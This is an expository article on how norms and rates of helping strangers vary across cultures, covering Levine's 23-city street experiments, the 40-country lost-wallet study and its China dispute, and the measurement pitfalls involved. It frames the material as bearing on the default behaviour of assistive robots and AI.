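# Cross-cultural variation in norms for helping strangers and what it means for assistive AI

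## What counts as a helping norm and what a helping default is

Norms for helping strangers are a group's shared beliefs about when its members should help someone they do not know. Both these beliefs and the amount of help people give vary from place to place. Researchers have studied this variation with surveys and with staged mishaps in the street, including a set of experiments in 23 cities. It now also matters to the engineers who make assistive AI, which is software or robots designed to help people with tasks, care or daily life. They must decide how the AI treats people it has never encountered before.

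A robot in the lobby of a public building might see a man enter, stumble and drop a folder of papers. It can do nothing, ask whether he wants help, pick up the papers, or call for medical help. The robot is embodied AI, meaning it senses and acts in physical space, so a bad choice could result in a machine handling someone's private documents or an injured man being left on the floor with no help coming.

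The man is a stranger to the robot and to the other visitors. A stranger is someone with whom the helper has no prior relationship and expects none. Bennett and Einolf (2017), in *Religion, Altruism, and Helping Strangers*, explain that people help those they know partly because they expect something back and partly to keep a good name. These reasons are much weaker with a stranger, who will probably never return the favour and whose friends will never hear of it. Einolf had earlier found that survey answers about helping strangers cluster separately from those about helping acquaintances, so people who do a great deal for their neighbours may still do little for the man in the lobby.

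If a robot gathers a man's dropped papers before he has said anything, it gives unasked help, which is help the recipient did not request. If the robot asks first, it is only making an offer, and any help it gives after he says "yes" is requested. Intervention means stepping into an emergency or a conflict between other people, such as by calling an ambulance or moving between the man and someone who had pushed him.

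### Behaviour, norm, expectation and wish

A researcher studying this scene could measure the helping rate, the share of trials in which a person who could help did so. She could also ask the bystanders what one should do or what they expect other people to do, or ask the man what he wants. These are four different measurements, and researchers can easily report one and draw conclusions about another.

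The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri supplies a vocabulary for the beliefs involved. Bicchieri (2016), in *Diagnosing Norms*, sorts them by whether they concern other people's conduct and opinions, and by whether they contain a "should". Applied to the lobby, her scheme looks like this:

| | Without a "should" | With a "should" |
|---|---|---|
| Not about other people's conduct or opinions | Factual belief: "He has hurt his knee." | Personal normative belief: "I should help him." |
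| About other people's conduct or opinions | Empirical expectation: "Most people here would help him." | Normative expectation: "Most people here think I should help him." |

Beliefs about what others approve of, she argues, usually predict behaviour better than a person's own convictions do.

A helping norm is a group's shared belief about when one should help, as distinct from how often its members do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* similarly defines norms as a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden. Bicchieri's definition is stricter. She holds that a social norm exists only where people prefer to conform because they expect others to conform and to approve of conforming. A survey that asks "should one help?" records only personal beliefs, which are not enough to meet her definition and can themselves be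 ambiguous. For example, two bystanders may both answer "no" when asked about touching a fallen man, one because he might sue and the other because touching him would shame him. A law protecting rescuers could change only the first bystander's mind.

The four measurements can differ. In a hypothetical baseline case, 70 of 100 bystanders in a lobby gather the papers. Nearly all of them think people should, nearly all expect others to, and the man is glad of the help.

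If the lights are dimmed so that it is hard to tell whether the man dropped the folder or put it down, the helping rate in this example falls to 40, even though nobody has changed their mind about what they owe a man who drops his papers. Niiya, Handron and Markus (2021) found a similar difference between countries. Japanese participants were less likely than Americans to help a stranger when the need was uncertain, but equally likely when it was clear.

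In a second town the rate is 70 again, and people still expect one another to pick up the papers, but they do it because loose paper on a stone floor is slippery, and nobody thinks anyone ought to. Bicchieri calls such a pattern a custom, something people do because it meets their own needs, like opening an umbrella in the rain. Counting helpers would not distinguish this custom from a norm. A norm can also exist when hardly anyone follows it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) cites a report on the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who hunted alone so that they would not have to share the catch. Their effort to avoid sharing suggests strongly that they still had a norm of sharing.

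Expectations can also change on their own. The 70 helpers could keep helping and feeling a duty to help, while each supposes that most of the others would walk past. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. The same encyclopedia entry describes a 1972 study in which every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would be.

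In the last case, the folder holds the man's medical results, and he would rather collect the pages himself. Every number measured from the bystanders stays the same, but their help is now unwelcome. Bicchieri's scheme has no category for the man's wish because it classifies only the beliefs of people deciding how to act. A robot that copied the local helping rate would give this man unwanted help seven times out of ten.

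### Helping defaults and locales

A helping default determines whether and how an assistive system helps before it has any information about the person in front of it. In the lobby, the default applies for the first few seconds. Once the man says "leave them, please", the robot has information about him, and a sensibly designed robot would act on that instead.

Every such robot has a default, whether or not anyone chose it. If the engineers never thought about stumbling visitors and wrote no rule for them, the robot goes on displaying its floor plan when the man stumbles, and his papers stay where they fell. The result for him is the same as if the engineers had deliberately decided that the robot should leave people alone. Doing nothing is one default and asking whether he wants help is another, but asking has a drawback, since he must answer a machine in public when he may prefer that nobody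 look at him.

Engineers could also give the robot different defaults in Lima and Oslo, and would usually do so by locale. Whether they should is a separate question. Mozilla's *Locale management* describes a locale in ordinary software as a combination of language, region, script and regional preferences for formatting data. Locales are identified by short tags, such as "en-US" for English in the United States, "es-CL" for Spanish in Chile, and "de" for German with no country specified. W3C's *Language Tags and Locale Identifiers for the World Wide Web* (2026) describes how software uses these tags to signal a user's preferences. For helping, a locale is the country, region or language setting by which a system's default could vary.

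A locale setting that works for formatting dates may be a poor guide to people's norms. The code "de" covers Germans, Austrians and many Swiss, and a robot in Santiago set to "es-CL" will sometimes face a visitor who has just arrived from Osaka. Even long residence is weak evidence of a person's norms, because people take their norms from what Bicchieri calls a reference network, the people whose conduct and opinion matter to them in a given decision. That network may be far away. She describes a man who had lived in Milan for twenty years and still acted on the honour code of his home village in Pakistan.

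### Individualism and collectivism

Much research on cultural differences, including differences in helping, uses a scale from individualism, which puts the person first, to collectivism, which puts the person's group first. The Dutch researcher Geert Hofstede introduced it as a measure in 1980. *New developments in Hofstede's Individualism-Collectivism* (Komisarof and Akaliyski, 2025) quotes his definition of it as "the degree to which people in a society are integrated into groups". At the individualist end, ties are loose and people look after themselves and their immediate family. At the collectivist end, people belong from birth to tight groups, often extended families, which protect them in return for loyalty.

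Conway and colleagues (2001) set out two predictions about collectivism and helping. Collectivism could mean more concern for others in general, or it could mean less concern for anyone outside the group, in which case it should go with less help for strangers. Under the second prediction, collectivists could still help members of their own group more than individualists do. For example, in a hypothetical individualist office lobby, 60 of 100 bystanders might help a man whoever he is. In a collectivist one, 90 might help if he wears the firm's badge, but only 30 if he is a stranger without one.

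The country scores also have problems. Hofstede based his mostly on surveys of IBM employees in 1967 and 1973. In *Individualism–Collectivism*, Akaliyski, Vignoles and colleagues (2025) built a new index from nationally representative surveys covering 102 countries and territories. It scores societies on freedom against conformity, tolerance against exclusion, and equality against discrimination. Harris (2025), summarising the results for the University of Sussex in *New Global Study debunks East vs West Cultural Stereotypes*, reports that the old scores placed the English-speaking West 27 points too far towards individualism and East Asia 22 points too far towards collectivism. On the new index, Japan and the United States differ by 2.2 points out of 100, and the most collectivist countries are Bangladesh, Egypt and Myanmar.

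Hofstede's scores still have some value. Komisarof and Akaliyski report that across 58 countries they correlate at 0.75 with an earlier revision, which Hofstede's former collaborator Michael Minkov published with a colleague in 2022. But the contrast in collectivism between Japan and the United States now looks very small, which weakens any explanation of differences in helping that rests on it. Akaliyski and colleagues also found no link between a society's individualism and greater selfishness. In *Advancing a dynamic approach to cultural psychology beyond stable dichotomies*, Üskül Loizides and Mesquita (2026) object to comparing two countries from opposite ends of the scale at all, because it encourages researchers to treat cultures as uniform and fixed.

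### Measurement equivalence

A test has measurement equivalence when it measures the same thing in every culture where researchers use it. For a questionnaire, this means that two people with the same opinion choose the same answer (*Correction for measurement error in invariance testing*).

Suppose people in two countries are equally willing to help the man in the lobby, and a survey asks them to rate their willingness from 1 to 7. The average is 6 in one country and 5 in the other, where everyone rates themselves one point lower to avoid seeming boastful. A researcher who compares the averages would wrongly conclude that people in the first country are more willing to help.

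Fischer and Karl (2019), in *A Primer to (Cross-Cultural) Multi-Group Invariance Testing Possibilities in R*, distinguish three levels of equivalence, each demanding more than the one before:

- **Configural:** the same questions are signs of the same underlying trait in every group.
- **Metric:** in addition, one step up the answer scale corresponds to the same increase in the trait everywhere. This allows a comparison of correlations, for instance whether older people are more willing to help in both countries.
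- **Scalar:** in addition, people with the same amount of the trait give the same answer, so that averages are comparable.

The boastfulness example passes the metric level but fails the scalar one, so a researcher could safely compare how willingness varies with age in the two countries, but not the countries' average willingness. Fischer and Karl complain that researchers too often compare averages even when the tests fail.

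Experiments with staged mishaps don't use a rating scale, but they have the same difficulty. In *The Kindness of Strangers*, Levine (2003) describes leaving stamped letters in the street to see whether passers-by would post them. People in Tel Aviv kept away from the envelopes because unclaimed packages there had too often contained bombs, so it would have been a mistake to score their caution as unkindness.

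### The ecological fallacy

Even perfectly comparable numbers can mislead if they describe places and the conclusion concerns people. The ecological fallacy is the error of inferring something about individuals from a pattern among countries or cities. Here is an invented case, with 100 bystanders in each of two cities, some individualist in outlook and some group-minded:

| City | Individualists who helped | Group-minded people who helped | All who helped |
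|---|---|---|---|
| North | 40 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 58 of 100 |
| South | 2 of 20 | 40 of 80 | 42 of 100 |
| Both | 42 of 100 | 58 of 100 | 100 of 200 |

Group-minded people helped more than individualists in North, in South, and overall, even though the more individualist city had the higher helping rate. Someone who saw only the city totals would wrongly conclude that individualists help more.

The arithmetic behind this comes from the sociologist W. S. Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950). City totals don't show how many individualists helped. If North has 80 individualists and 58 helpers, anywhere from 38 to 58 of the individualists could have helped. Robinson showed the effect in the 1930 United States census. Foreign birth and illiteracy had a weak positive correlation of 0.118 among individuals, but the correlation across the 48 states was −0.526,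 so states with more immigrants tended to have less illiteracy. That can happen if immigrants settle mainly where most people can read.

Modern comparisons between countries show similar reversals. In *Mind the level*, Kuppens and Pollet (2014) reanalysed survey data in which people in richer countries reported less meaning in life on average. They found that individuals with higher incomes reported slightly more meaning.

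Individualism poses a deeper problem, because it may not be a coherent trait in individuals at all. *Cultural differences are not always reducible to individual differences* describes a large study with ten measures of whether people see themselves as independent of others or bound up with them. The measures separated the groups as expected but hardly correlated across individuals, so someone who looked independent on one could easily look interdependent on another. Hofstede had warned that "cultures are not king-size individuals". A robot that knew its country's exact score would still know very little about the man getting up off the floor.

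## Field experiments on helping in 23 cities

The best-known ranking of how readily people help strangers comes from staged mishaps in the street. Between 1992 and 1997, the American psychologist Robert Levine, Ara Norenzayan and more than 20 other students from Levine's university in Fresno, California, ran these experiments in 23 large cities around the world. They dropped pens, limped and pretended to be blind, and counted how often passers-by helped. Levine, Norenzayan and Philbrick published the results in 2001 as *Cross-cultural differences in helping strangers*. The overall helping rate ranged from 93% in Rio de Janeiro to 40% in Kuala Lumpur.

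Earlier field studies were much smaller. Conway, Ryder and colleagues (2001), in *Intranational Cultural Variation*, knew of none that had compared more than four cultures. In one study they describe, Feldman (1968) ran experiments in Paris, Athens and Boston. On average, Bostonians helped most and Athenians least. This fits the prediction that collectivists do less for outsiders, since Greece has the most collectivist Hofstede score of the three countries. But Feldman also varied whether the person in need was a compatriot or a foreigner, and Athenians generally helped the foreigner more, which is hard to reconcile with that prediction. Feldman suggested that Greeks treat a foreign visitor as a temporary member of their own group. Conway and colleagues were unconvinced, and three cities are too few to settle the question.

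### Three staged mishaps

In the first test Levine describes, the experimenter dropped a pen, seemingly without noticing, just when a stranger walking towards him would see it fall. The trial counted as help if the stranger told him about the pen. The team tried this on 424 people.

In the second test, the experimenter wore a leg brace and limped. He dropped several magazines when a passer-by came within 20 feet (about 6 metres), then struggled to pick them up. Passers-by counted as helping if they gathered the magazines or offered to. This test had 493 trials.

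In the third experiment, which the team ran 281 times, the experimenter pretended to be blind. He reached the kerb of a busy junction just as the light turned green and waited. The team recorded help if anyone offered it before the light changed.

Under that scoring rule, the crossing rate measures something different from the pen and magazine rates. A pen trial tested one approaching stranger, while a crossing trial tested everyone who came past during one green light. If each passer-by in every city had a one-in-five chance of offering help, independently of the others, the man would get an offer in 49% of trials with three passers-by and 89% of trials with ten. A city could therefore do well on this test because its junctions are busy or its green lights are long.

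All three tests also recorded help only as yes or no, although the kind of help varied widely. New Yorkers who noticed the dropped pen typically called out that it had fallen and kept walking. People in Rio were more likely to return it, sometimes running to catch up. At the crossing, helpful New Yorkers often waited for the green light, said curtly that it was safe and walked ahead. In friendlier cities, people offered to walk the experimenter across and asked whether he needed anything else, and some experimenters had trouble getting away from their helpers. Levine clearly prefers the warmer kind of help, but a blind person who wants to cross alone might not, and sighted experimenters pretending to be blind could not report what a blind person would want.

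### The tests that failed to translate

Levine started with five tests that he had already used in American cities. He dropped two from the international comparison because they depended on local conditions that had little to do with kindness.

One was the lost-letter test. Besides the fear of bombs in Tel Aviv, the team ran into a scam in El Salvador, where con men were dropping letters on purpose. When someone picked one up, a man would appear, insist that it had contained cash, and bully the finder into paying. In Tirana, residents warned the team that a posted letter probably wouldn't arrive. Many poorer cities had no working street mailboxes, so people had to walk to the central post office to post a letter. In India, where 52% of people could not read at the time, letters played no part in many people's lives. Levine concedes that he and his colleagues should have been "less ethnocentric"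 in designing the test.

In the other test, the team asked people for change for a coin. In Tel Aviv, nobody seemed to understand why a person would need small change. In Kolkata, hardly anyone had any because of a shortage across India. One man in Buenos Aires said he was too broke to make change, and the team could not decide how to score him. Visitors to Kiev were told never to open a wallet in the street.

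These are failures of measurement equivalence, which are harder to detect in a street experiment because it has no questionnaire items to check statistically. The team discovered these problems only because experimenters noticed odd reactions and asked about them.

The three remaining tests had milder versions of the same problem. Widyaka Nusapati, an experimenter in Jakarta, reported that people there don't usually bother to help someone with a minor leg injury, and thought the test might work if the limb were missing. In Tokyo and parts of the United States, traffic lights make distinctive sounds for blind people, so a blind man at the kerb seems to need less help. The Tokyo experimenter also felt so bound by local civility that it was nearly impossible to fake an injury or blindness, and Levine left the city out of the ranking. Yet several people in Tokyo who found lost letters delivered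 them by hand.

Japan's absence is unfortunate because psychologists have a specific explanation for why a low helping rate there might be misleading. Niiya and colleagues, whose Japanese participants held back only when the need was unclear, attribute this to a worry that stepping in without understanding what the other person needs could do harm. A limping man who has dropped his magazines is in fairly obvious difficulty, but a man who has dropped a pen and walks on may not care about it, and a man standing at a green light may be waiting for a friend.

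### The ranking and its margin of error

These are some of the 23 cities, with the results that Levine singles out:

| City | Overall rank | Results on particular tests |
|---|---|---|
| Rio de Janeiro | 1 (93%) | Help at the crossing in every trial; more than three times New York's rate for the pen |
| San José, Costa Rica | 2 | Help at the crossing in every trial; more than three times New York's rate for the hurt leg |
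| Lilongwe | 3 | Help at the crossing in every trial |
| Kolkata | 4 | More than three times New York's rate for the hurt leg |
| Shanghai | 8 | More than three times New York's rate for the hurt leg |
| Prague | 10 | Help at the crossing in every trial |
| Bangkok | 17 | Help at the crossing in under half the trials |
| New York | 22 | 22nd for the pen and the hurt leg, 13th at the crossing |
| Kuala Lumpur | 23 (40%) | Help at the crossing in under half the trials |

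Each perfect score comes from only about 12 trials, since the 23 cities had 281 crossing trials in total. If the experimenter got help in 12 out of 12 trials, the 95% interval (the range of true rates reasonably consistent with the result) runs from about 76% to 100%. For 6 out of 12, it runs from about 25% to 75%, so the two intervals almost meet. A city where a blind man would get an offer of help 90% of the time has a 28% chance of a perfect score in 12 trials.

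If two cities picked in advance had the same true rate of helping, a gap as wide as 12 against 6 would arise by chance in roughly one comparison in 70. But 23 cities make 253 possible pairs, so a few pairs would probably show a gap that large even if every city were equally helpful.

Chance affects the overall scores less because they combine all three tests. If the trials were spread evenly, each city also had about 18 pen trials and 21 magazine trials. A city with a true helping rate of 70% on every test would then have a margin of error of about 13 points either way on its overall score, and two such cities would need to differ by about 18 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The scores fall 53 points from Rio in first place to Kuala Lumpur in 23rd, an average of about 2.4 points per place. As a rule of thumb, the order of two cities therefore means little unless they are at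 least seven or eight places apart.

By that standard, the difference between the top and bottom of the list is reliable. People in Rio, San José and Lilongwe helped the experimenters more often than people in Singapore, New York and Kuala Lumpur. The order within each group is not reliable, and neither is most of the order in the middle, where eighth-placed Shanghai and thirteenth-placed Budapest could easily swap places if the experiments were repeated.

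These margins account only for chance variation in who walked past, not for differences between experimenters. Levine's anecdotes from Jakarta, Tokyo and El Salvador each concern a single experimenter. If one man limps more convincingly than another, or looks more foreign, that affects his city's score. Feldman's findings in Athens suggest that looking foreign could raise or lower the score.

The cities' rankings were only loosely consistent from one test to another. The combined score had a reliability of 0.55, on a scale from 0 to 1 that reflects how consistently the separate tests order the cities; researchers usually hope for 0.7 or more. New York was next to last on two tests but about average on the third, which measured help for blind pedestrians, so a study using only that test would have rated the city as ordinary.

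### Wealth, pace of life and *simpatia*

Levine, Norenzayan and Philbrick then tested whether a city's helpfulness was related to purchasing power per head, walking speed (a measure of the pace of life), population, individualism, or *simpatia*, a Latin American and Spanish ideal of being friendly and obliging. Purchasing power and *simpatia* were most strongly related to helping.

Cities in poorer countries tended to be more helpful. The correlation between helping and purchasing power was −0.43, and purchasing power accounted for about 15% of the variation between cities (adjusted R² = 0.15). Rio, Lilongwe and Kolkata fit the pattern, as do New York and Singapore. Vienna and Copenhagen are exceptions, since both are rich but ranked fifth and seventh for helpfulness.

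The researchers used a significance threshold of 0.15, where most psychologists use 0.05. At 0.15, an explanation with no real relationship to helping would pass about one time in seven. If five such explanations were independent, the chance that at least one would pass would be 56%. The purchasing-power result is stronger, since a correlation of −0.43 across 23 cities corresponds to a p-value of about 0.04, but it would still fail the strictest common correction for testing five explanations, which requires 0.01.

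Poorer cities might also score higher even if people there have the same sense of what they owe a stranger. A pen may seem more worth returning where people have less money. Audible traffic signals cost money, and if richer cities have more of them, fewer people there will think that a blind man at a crossing needs help.

The relationship with wealth also reverses within countries. Zwirner and Raihani (2020), in *Neighbourhood wealth, not urbanicity, predicts prosociality towards strangers*, point out that a later study of 24 American cities found more help where average purchasing power was higher. In their own trials in Britain, people in wealthier neighbourhoods helped more. Poverty itself therefore does not seem to explain why people in Lilongwe help more than people in New York.

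Walking speed was more weakly related to helping. Levine reports that people in slower cities tended to help more, but pedestrians in Vienna and Copenhagen walk fast and were very kind to the experimenters, while those in Kuala Lumpur walk more slowly and helped least. Levine's first US study found no link between pace of life and helping; Conway and colleagues give the correlation as −0.02. In a later summary that draws on the 24-city study, Levine nevertheless lists a slower pace of life among the features of the more helpful American cities. Population and individualism did not reliably predict helping across the 23 cities either.

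The *simpatia* comparison was between five cities (Rio, San José, Madrid, San Salvador and Mexico City), which averaged 83%, and the rest, which averaged 66%. Levine's explanation comes from his colleague Aroldo Rodrigues, who spent most of his career at universities in Rio. Rodrigues says that people there very much want others to see them as *simpático* (agreeable, good-natured and pleasant to deal with), and that going out of one's way for strangers is part of that image. He adds that a *simpático* person need not be honest or moral.

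If Rodrigues is right, *simpatia* comes close to a norm in Bicchieri's strict sense, because people conform partly to meet what they believe others expect of them. It would also explain why helpers in Rio ran after the experimenter when they could have just shouted. But nobody asked the passers-by what they expected or felt obliged to do, so the link between the ideal and the returned pens is a guess. The five cities are also less than five independent pieces of evidence, because they are linked by language and colonial history and share much else that could be the cause. A Romance language alone is evidently not enough for a high ranking, since Bucharest came 14th and Rome 16th.

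Knafo, Schwartz and Levine (2009) later tested a more specific cultural explanation in *Helping strangers is lower in Embedded cultures*. They scored countries on embeddedness, the degree to which a culture treats the extended in-group rather than the individual as the basic social unit, and compared these scores with helping in three field experiments across 21 countries. People in more embedded cultures helped strangers less, and the relationship was strong among both wealthy and developing countries. Wealth also correlates with helping, so analyzing all the countries together could have hidden this pattern. However, the study appears to reanalyze the experiments described in this section, with about ten countries in each group. It supports the idea that concern for one's own circle can come at a stranger's expense, but a new set of cities would provide a much better test.

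### Differences inside one country

One city represented each country in the ranking. New York represented the United States, though Levine already had reason to think it unusual. In the early 1990s, he and his students had run their five tests in 36 American cities, and New York came last on the tests combined. It rose to 35th when they added donations per person to United Way, a large charity campaign. Rochester, in the same state, came first. The United States would presumably have ranked higher if the international team had used Rochester's figures.

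People in small and medium-sized cities in the Southeast helped most, and those in large cities in the Northeast and on the West Coast helped least. Levine found that population density was by far the best predictor of helping, ahead of crime, pace of life, economic conditions, noise and air pollution. Cities with more than about 1,500 people per square mile (roughly 580 per square kilometre) tended to score low. He argues that crowding makes people anonymous and isolated, so they feel less responsible for how they treat others.

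Zwirner and Raihani expected to find the same in Britain but did not. They ran 1,367 trials in 37 neighbourhoods across 12 cities and 12 towns and villages, using lost letters, dropped cards and a pedestrian stepping out to cross the road. Neither population density nor city life made a detectable difference, but the odds of getting help were a little over twice as high in wealthier neighbourhoods. Their town neighbourhoods were fairly dense, averaging about 2,100 people per square kilometre, and they deliberately left out London, so the study doesn't rule out an effect at very low or very high densities. The results suggest that a researcher who tests only city centres could mistake the effects of deprivation for those of crowding.

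Even within one city, two neighbourhoods can differ greatly on some tests of helping and little on others. In *Variation in Cooperative Behaviour within a Single City*, Nettle, Colléony and Cockerill (2011) compared two neighbourhoods of Newcastle upon Tyne about 6 kilometres apart, one affluent and the other among the most deprived 1% in England. Residents who completed a survey received £10 and could give some of it to someone else or to a charity. On average they gave away £5.55 in the affluent neighbourhood and £1.35 in the deprived one, where people also returned fewer lost letters. But when researchers dropped keys or a glove in the street, or asked for change or directions to a hospital, people in the two neighbourhoods were about equally helpful.

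Conway and colleagues compared the results of the 36-city study with an index of collectivism for the American states, and again the relationship depended on the test. More collectivist states gave less to United Way (a correlation of −0.48) and returned somewhat fewer lost letters (−0.27). The correlations were close to zero for the three tests that Levine's team later used around the world (0.15 for the pen, 0.16 for the hurt leg and −0.13 for the blind pedestrian). Conway and colleagues suggest that collectivist places may do relatively well when help is spontaneous and the recipient is present, and worse when it takes planning and the recipient is out of sight. This is a hypothesis, since it rests on only six tests. Still, the choice of tests can determine whether collectivists look more or less helpful than individualists.

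### Later comparisons

Some of the American results recurred in the later 24-city study, which Levine carried out with Stephen Reysen. New York came last again, and Knoxville, which had been fifth of 36 in the earlier ranking, came first. The agreement between the two studies strengthens the evidence about New York, although both come from Levine's own programme.

Larger international comparisons have used other tasks, so they cannot confirm or overturn the order of the 23 cities. An experiment in 40 countries used lost wallets, which tested honesty as well as helpfulness. *Social mindfulness and prosociality vary across the globe* measured small acts of consideration that require little or no sacrifice, with 8,354 participants in 31 samples from industrialised countries and regions. It also found considerable variation between countries. Of the country characteristics examined, good performance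 on environmental protection, which Levine's team had not tested, was the most strongly associated with considerate choices.

Small changes in the situation can affect helping as much as differences between cities do. In Zwirner and Raihani's British trials, 21% of pedestrians helped pick up the dropped cards when the experimenter only looked at them, and 47% did when she asked, "Could you help me, please?" People walking alone helped about twice as often as people with a companion. Levine cites a 1975 study with a larger effect, in which the psychologist Thomas Moriarty staged thefts of a radio from an unattended blanket on a New York beach. Only 20% of the people nearby intervened. When the owner had first asked them to watch the radio, 95% of those who agreed intervened. That 75-point difference is larger than the 53-point difference between Rio and Kuala Lumpur.

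Levine thinks the ranking describes places more than the people in them. He cites research in which where people grew up had less to do with helping than where they were living at the time, and he expects that both Brazilians and New Yorkers would help more in Ipanema than in Manhattan. When his team talked to New Yorkers who had not helped, many said they cared deeply about strangers in need but had learned to be wary because they had seen too many people fake blindness or a limp. Others worried that the stranger would not want their help. One woman had gently offered her arm to a frail old man with a red-tipped cane who seemed unable to cross the road, and he barked that he would ask for help when he wanted it.

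## Lost wallets in 40 countries and the dispute over China

Levine's team ran about 1,200 trials in 23 cities. *Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019) reported 17,303 trials in 355 cities across 40 countries. In each trial, a research assistant handed in a supposedly lost wallet at a reception desk, and the team recorded whether someone emailed the owner. China had the lowest rate of emails, but when Chinese researchers repeated the experiment, they found most of the wallets safe behind the desk. This started a dispute about whether an email to the owner measures the same thing in every country.

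### What the researchers counted

The wallets were transparent card cases, so the person at the desk could see the contents without opening them. Each held a grocery list, a key and three identical business cards with a common local male name and an email address. Some held no money and others held the local equivalent of US$13.45, adjusted for purchasing power.

The assistants went to banks, hotels, post offices, cultural venues such as museums, and police stations or other public offices. Each told an employee that he had found the wallet around the corner and was in a hurry, asked "Can you please take care of it?" and left. Every wallet had its own email address, and the researchers recorded the messages that arrived within 100 days.

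The helper here is an employee at work rather than a passer-by, and the owner is an absent stranger. The research assistant asks the employee only to take care of the wallet. A clerk who put it in a drawer and waited for the owner did what the assistant asked, but got the same score as a clerk who threw it away.

The researchers mainly wanted to know whether money tempts people to keep a wallet. On average, employees reported 51% of the wallets with money and 40% of those without it. Money raised the rate in 38 of the 40 countries; the exceptions were Mexico and Peru, according to CBS News' *Lost your wallet?*. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the team also tested wallets containing US$94.15, and the combined rate rose from 46% with no money to 61% with the smaller sum and 72% with the larger one. Most of the 299 members of the public who predicted the American results expected fewer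 reports as the sum grew, and so did about half of 279 academic economists.

Cohn and colleagues attribute the result to concern for the owner and a dislike of feeling like a thief. A key matters only to its owner, and employees in the same three countries were 9.2 percentage points less likely to report a wallet with money but no key than one with both. Survey respondents there said failing to return a wallet would feel more like stealing when it held more money. Fear of getting caught seems a poor explanation, because security cameras and onlookers made no meaningful difference to the effect of money.

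The rates varied far more between countries than between the two kinds of wallet. CBS News gives these figures:

| Country | Reported without money | Reported with money |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 74% | 79% |
| United States | 39% | 57% |
| China | 7% | 22% |

Across both kinds of wallet, the country averages ranged from 14% in China to 76% in Switzerland. Among wallets containing money, Denmark had the highest rate, at 82%, according to Swissinfo. Taipei Times (2019) described Switzerland and Norway as "topping the honesty list", with Peru, Morocco and China at the bottom.

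### Email, WeChat and the lost-property drawer

Critics quickly objected to the use of email. South China Morning Post's *Are people in China less honest than Americans and Europeans?* pointed out that people in China are far more likely to contact one another, even strangers, through the messaging app WeChat, and often ignore emails even at work. Chinese readers made the same point on Hacker News, a technology forum where one of the study's authors was answering questions. Some added that many receptionists have no work email account, and that a front desk in China normally keeps lost property until the owner returns.

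The author replied that the team had used World Bank data to adjust the results for differences in email use, and that the new ranking correlated with the old one at over 0.90. Hotels, which rely on email more than the other institutions, showed the same pattern.

These checks make it unlikely that email use explains the ranking as a whole, but they are weaker evidence about any one country. If China had moved from 40th place to 8th while the other 39 countries kept their order, the two rankings would still have correlated at 0.90. One reader also objected that the World Bank data could show how many Chinese firms had email, but not how many were willing to use it.

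Japan is missing from this ranking, as it was from Levine's. The author explained on Hacker News that the team had planned to include it, but people in pilot tests took the wallets to nearby police booths instead of contacting the owner, so the researchers sensibly concluded that their method would not work there. Chinese readers asked why the researchers had not applied the same reasoning to desks in China that hold lost property for the owner to collect.

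### Going back for the wallets

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested the objection by repeating the experiment in China and then trying to recover the wallets. More than 100 staff and students from 14 Chinese universities took part, according to a China Daily article on 网易 (NetEase), *中国人诚信度排名垫底?* ("Do Chinese people rank last for honesty?"). They handed in 496 wallets in ten cities. Only 27.4% of the wallets led to an email, but the team recovered 77.8%.

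*China Derangement Syndrome*, a post on the blog Heretical Insights that argues Western commentators misjudge China, breaks these figures down by whether the wallet held money. Employees emailed about 22% of the time when the wallet had no money and 33% when it did. The team recovered 77% of the wallets without money and 79% of those with it. Money therefore made an email more likely, as in the original study, but barely changed the recovery rate.

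Yang and colleagues describe their email rate of 27% as similar to the original 14%, but it is nearly twice as high. With roughly 400 wallets in the first experiment and 496 in the second, a gap that large would hardly ever arise by chance. It may be partly due to who handed in the wallets. The 2019 assistants came from German-speaking universities, and the author who commented on Hacker News guessed that employees would have reported more wallets if the finder had seemed local.

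The 78% recovery rate shows that employees in China can keep a wallet safe without emailing its owner. It doesn't show where China ranks among the 40 countries, because nobody went back for the wallets in the other 39. Employees anywhere might hand over a wallet on request even if they would never write to the owner. If Swiss employees would return 95% of wallets on request, China might still rank low, but if they would return 78%, the two countries would differ only in how often employees email the owner.

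### Collectivism and collinearity

Yang and colleagues also proposed that people in individualist cultures tend to contact the owner, while people in collectivist cultures tend to keep the wallet safe until the owner comes. As evidence, they reported that more collectivist countries had lower email rates in the original data, and that wallets in their own data were more often recoverable in more collectivist provinces of China. They measured a province's collectivism mainly by the share of its farmland used for rice paddies, on the theory that growing rice requires more cooperation than growing wheat.

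Three of the original authors, led by David Tannenbaum, replied in a letter to the journal that the provincial result came from a statistical mistake. Their supplement, *Additional Details for "A Closer Look at Civic Honesty in Collectivist Cultures"*, gives the calculations.

The mistake was to include both city indicators and the rice figure in the same statistical model. A city indicator is a separate adjustment for each city, and it absorbs everything that raises or lowers that city's average recovery rate. The rice figure is the same for every wallet in a city, so the indicators leave no differences between cities for it to explain. Statisticians call this perfect collinearity, and it means that the data cannot separate the effect of collectivism from the effect of being in a particular city.

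Suppose that rice takes up 10% of the farmland around city A and 60% around city B, and that the team recovers 70% of the wallets in A and 80% in B. Each row below fits these results exactly:

| Assumed effect of each extra point of rice | Starting level | Adjustment for city B | Result for A | Result for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | +10 | 70 | 80 |
| +0.2 | 68 | 0 | 70 | 80 |
| +1 | 60 | −40 | 70 | 80 |
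| −1 | 80 | +60 | 70 | 80 |

Rice could have a positive effect, a negative effect or none, and the city adjustment would make up the difference. Statistical software can produce a single answer only by leaving out one of the adjustments, and the answer depends on which one it omits.

Tannenbaum and his co-authors showed this by changing the reference city, the one with which the model compares the others. This choice should not affect the result for collectivism. Yet recovery rose by 0.456 points for each extra percentage point of rice when Beijing was the reference, and fell by 1.989 points when Shanghai was. Both results were statistically significant, and both versions of the model fitted the data equally well. When the researchers listed the city indicators before the rice figure, the software dropped the rice figure.

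Without the city indicators, the estimate fell to 0.097 and was no longer significant. Collectivism had no significant effect in any of 4,400 corrected models, which covered 550 combinations of the other variables, each with two types of regression, two measures of collectivism and two definitions of recovery. The null result is therefore very unlikely to depend on a convenient choice of model, but all 4,400 models use the same wallets from the same ten cities.

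Ten cities are too few to rule out a real effect. The corrected estimate has a standard error of 0.062, so a province with 50 percentage points more rice than another could plausibly have a recovery rate anywhere from 1 point lower to 11 points higher. The true uncertainty is larger, because this calculation treats wallets in the same city as unrelated.

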